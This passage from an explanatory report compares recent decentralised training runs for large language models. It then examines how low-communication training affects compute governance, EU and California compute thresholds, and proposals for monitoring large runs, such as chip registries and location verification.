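The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, both trained in conventional clusters. It did worse than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and some of Covenant-72B's advantage may come from better training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet.

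The run closest to the SETI@home idea came from Pluralis Research. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Agora uses neither DeMo nor DiLoCo, though its nodes also take optimizer steps on their own between exchanges. It splits the model into seven stages, and each node holds only one, so a consumer card does not need enough memory for the whole model. Peng and colleagues had acknowledged this memory requirement as an obstacle for DisTrO. A batch of text passes through one node from every stage, and compression reduces the data sent between stages by a factor of about 100. Nodes that hold the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

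The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a centralized H100 system, and Avraham and colleagues report that its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. Pluralis kept some functions centralized. It ran a few nodes itself, hosted the services that saved and monitored the model, and used a single gatekeeper program to check each new node's software and assign the node to a stage.

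### How far these runs are from the frontier

The table compares the four pre-training runs with available token counts. The compute figures follow the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Approved | DiLoCo |
| Consilience (version tested) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved | DeMo/DisTrO |
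| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Open | SparseLoCo |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | Open | Agora |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculated that it would close in about five and a half years.

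The two runs that developers described in 2026 papers fall short of that trend. Covenant-72B was within Epoch AI's range for 2025, and Pluralis-8B was below it. A run twenty times the top of that range would take more than 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods to save bandwidth, DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Because a larger model also needs more training data, training it would take about 64 times as much compute. Communicating while computation continues could add another factor of four. Together these would bring a run to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or in combination, and that some will not work.

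It considers hardware harder to obtain. Frontier companies can afford efficient data centres of their own and have little reason to train over the internet, so decentralised projects must attract GPUs from other owners. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, with less than 2% in each of the largest data centres, but it is much less certain how many a project could attract.

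Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate how large decentralised training networks could grow. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same investment in AI hardware could support a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, but it did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

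Some of the supporting numbers need correction. Epoch AI says its range would allow the current growth to continue for three to six years, but at 20 times a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Its starting point, a throughput of 9×10^17 FLOP per second for Covenant AI's network, also looks too high. That is about 300 times below a frontier data centre, and at that speed Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7×10^16 FLOP per second and a run of about 80 days. The gap between the network and a frontier data centre would then be more than 4,000 times.

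## What low-communication training changes for monitoring and regulation

A government that wants to oversee the most powerful AI models has to know who is training them. Many proposals focus on the hardware, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the main argument for it. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. The paper lists four useful properties of computing power: large amounts of it are detectable, its owners can exclude others from using it, regulators can measure it, and a few firms dominate its supply. DisTrO and similar methods weaken detectability considerably and the other three properties much less.

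### The four properties of computing power

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the building that houses it needs cooling, permits and a large power connection. When developers had to keep their GPUs together, a very large training run required a very large site. Low-communication methods let them split a run across smaller sites, so an inspector can no longer rule out a site's involvement in a large run because the site is small. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that decentralised training might make large runs harder to detect in this way.

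How hard a training run is to detect depends on how finely the developer divides it among sites. Epoch AI describes companies splitting a 10-gigawatt run into ten sites of one gigawatt, each about 40 times the size of the cluster above and still easy to find. Thousands of small sites would be harder to find, but DeMo is better suited to a few large ones, which limits the loss of detectability. Finding a data centre tells regulators little about what its chips are computing, and Sastry and colleagues note that regulators would need reports from its owner to learn that.

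DisTrO weakens excludability less, because it reduces the data that workers exchange, not the computation they perform. A run of a given size still needs roughly as many chip-hours, or more if the method makes training less efficient. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, therefore expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. A single cloud company has less power to exclude a developer, because the developer can combine chips from several owners.

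Limits on fast connections between chips lose much more of their value. Sastry and colleagues discussed chips that would communicate at full speed within an authorised group and only slowly outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version that caps outside communication at 1 gigabyte per second. The Covenant-72B run reportedly used slower connections than that. Ansari rates such limits as speculative and cites a warning that progress in distributed training makes their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". Controls on the links inside a server could still have some effect, because most of the internet-trained models needed a machine with several tightly connected GPUs at each site. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could cover this equipment, as well as the speed of GPU memory.

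Computing power also remains measurable. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the total at six FLOP per parameter per token, wherever the GPUs are. If the developer publishes nothing, a regulator would have to combine records from every site.

Low-communication training changes where people can use chips after buying them, but the supply of chips is as concentrated as before. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

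### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres, partly because enough electricity is hard to get in one place. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central organisation coordinates them.

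No training protocol had fully achieved the second model when Kryś and colleagues wrote. The runs described above all kept some central functions, such as Covenant-72B's validator and Pluralis's gatekeeper, so an authority concerned about any of these runs would have had an organisation to contact.

Some proposals for managing catastrophic risk depend on being able to shut down a dangerous model, but a network without a centre might offer no point at which to intervene. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. Stopping a DisTrO run would not remove the model either, because every worker holds a full copy and participants could keep the latest version. An Agora node holds only part of the model, so it could not keep the whole model on its own.

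Kryś and colleagues also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run into parts that each stay below the threshold for oversight. They consider this much more feasible than before, but do not know how likely anyone is to try it. Detecting it would require cloud companies to share information, and they think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

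Their third concern is proliferation, the spread of advanced capabilities to more people. Decentralised training would matter most for proliferation if companies that now release their models openly stopped doing so, a possibility that led Nous to start DisTrO. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit decentralised networks especially well, which fits Nous's experience with Hermes 4.3.

They take no position on whether decentralisation is good or bad overall, but they do list benefits. Owners of private data, such as car telemetry or recorded conversations, could help train a model without handing the data to an AI company. Countries could also cooperate without moving data across borders. Training on private data is still only a possibility for Psyche, whose first run used web text and code.

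The other benefit is less concentrated power, which is why Nous regards decentralisation as a force for good. Supporters of compute governance share part of this concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could entrench powerful companies and authoritarian governments, and recommend legal safeguards against abuse.

Low-communication training may do less to spread power than Nous hopes. Large companies can adopt any method that works, and they own far more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help the leading companies get around energy limits and reinforce their dominance. Hardware requirements also limit who can take part, except in Agora. Psyche's first run offered a role to smaller cloud companies and well-equipped laboratories, but not to most individuals.

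### Which laws apply to these runs

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law two months later. The table compares the EU and California thresholds with the about 4.8×10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B, the largest of the four pre-training runs compared earlier.

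| Threshold (FLOP) | Legal effect | Position of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU guidelines) | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | About 5 times above |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | About 21 times below |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | The model counts as a frontier model | About 200 times below |

Consilience would have stayed below the EU's 10^25 line even if Nous had completed its original plan, which called for about half that much compute. But at Epoch AI's growth rate of 20-fold a year, which the 2026 runs did not match, record runs after Covenant-72B would reach that line in about a year and California's in less than two.

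The lowest threshold is 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B and the tested version of Consilience already meet both conditions. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below the threshold, but the Commission can still treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

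A company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), charging for hosted access can end the exemption. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

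Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. Preventing theft would be difficult for a network like Psyche, because DisTrO requires every participant to hold the whole model. The Commission can also impose these duties on the provider of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

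When a run has dozens of contributors, it can be unclear who the provider is. The Commission looks at who develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the work or the group as a whole, depending partly on their contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. On that reading, the provider of Consilience would be Nous, not a company that merely lent GPUs. Nous is also easy to identify, with funding that Kryś and colleagues put at $50 million. The rule would be much harder to apply to a protocol with no coordinator and no company behind it.

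Nous's shift to post-training may reduce its regulatory obligations. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training usually takes far less than that, so Nous probably has fewer obligations for Hermes 4.3 than for a model it trained from scratch.

California's definition covers organisers more directly. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether someone who lends GPUs has trained the model under this definition. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue below that which organised a run above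 10^26 FLOP would still have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model, and report critical safety incidents.

None of these thresholds depends on where the computers are, so spreading a run across 20 sites does not take it outside the law. It can, however, make the run harder for an authority to notice. This has not been a problem with the projects covered here, because their developers announced the runs and published the results, and Psyche's coordinator operates on a public blockchain. It would be a problem with a developer who wanted to avoid attention.

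### The case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that this difficulty is one of several reasons to give up on thresholds as a lasting basis for regulation. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. A higher threshold can miss capable models, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. A training threshold also does not measure the ability that models gain after training by spending more time reasoning about each question.

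Decentralised training also creates an enforcement problem. Ball considered a rule that would require data centres to check the identity of customers who buy enough computing to train a large model. If each facility applies the threshold separately, a run spread across several facilities may never trigger a check. Ball also doubted that governments can control AI development, and thought restrictions would probably push it out of sight, as in the "War on Drugs". Ball argued that governments should instead build institutions that can cope with widely available AI.

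When Ball's essay appeared, it was unclear whether one training run could use data centres owned by different companies. Nous showed in December 2024 that this was possible, when it trained its 15-billion-parameter model on hardware from several providers. Ball thought a network of millions of home computers was unlikely, and no network close to that size has trained a large model since.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, defends compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying which models need closer examination, while accepting that training compute is an imprecise measure of risk. The main advantage of a threshold is that developers can estimate the total compute before they start training, whereas tests of a model's abilities come after they have spent most of the money. Those tests also lack common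 standards, and a developer can choose ones that give a convenient result. The article recommends regular updates, additional criteria and outside verification, because a threshold has little effect if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has crossed it.

The two positions overlap. Ball accepted thresholds as a temporary way to identify the largest companies' models, and the article does not propose relying on thresholds alone. The objection based on decentralised training is strongest against rules that measure each site separately, such as one in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Besides setting a 10^26 threshold for models, the order required companies to report large computing clusters, but it defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. The EU and California count the compute used for the whole model, so their thresholds avoid this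 flaw, although regulators still need a way to check the total.

Ball's argument about efficiency does not depend on DisTrO. Sastry and colleagues accept that reaching any given level of ability takes less computing over time, but expect the most capable models to keep requiring the most. If so, compute rules can still cover those models while older capabilities spread. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its forecasts that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

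### Proposed ways to monitor large runs

Ansari found that the EU and the United States relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Low-communication training makes this gap more important, and it strengthens the case for measures that track chips over measures focused on a single building.

A chip registry would give each advanced AI chip an identity and record its owners from the factory onwards. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their proposals, and Ansari considers one feasible in the near term because so few factories make these chips. A registry would show who holds large numbers of chips, even when they are spread over many places, but not how they are used.

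Location verification could help keep the registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could support such a system for less than $1 million over several years. Counting operations on the chip itself would measure the chip's use more directly, but that would take up to four years to develop and about four more to deploy widely.

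Customer checks would require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of computing. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so each could do this fairly easily. They could address the weakness Ball identified by combining their information, but Sastry and colleagues warn that usage records can expose private data and trade secrets. They recommend collecting only limited information and exempting small users.

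Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, but it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspections work best when inspectors have other information about where to look. Employees are one possible source, and California's law provides for confidential treatment of whistleblower reports and, from 2027, an annual public summary of them. The law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so people who lend GPUs to a run without being employed by its organiser might be able to report them too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

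Whether to regulate consumer GPUs is a harder choice. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude them from most controls to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. In 2024 they also wrote that massively decentralised training on gaming GPUs was technically infeasible. Pluralis has since trained a model mainly on consumer cards, so this is no longer true in general. But that run used nearly 400 times less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Extending registries to millions of home computers to monitor runs that small would intrude on many people.
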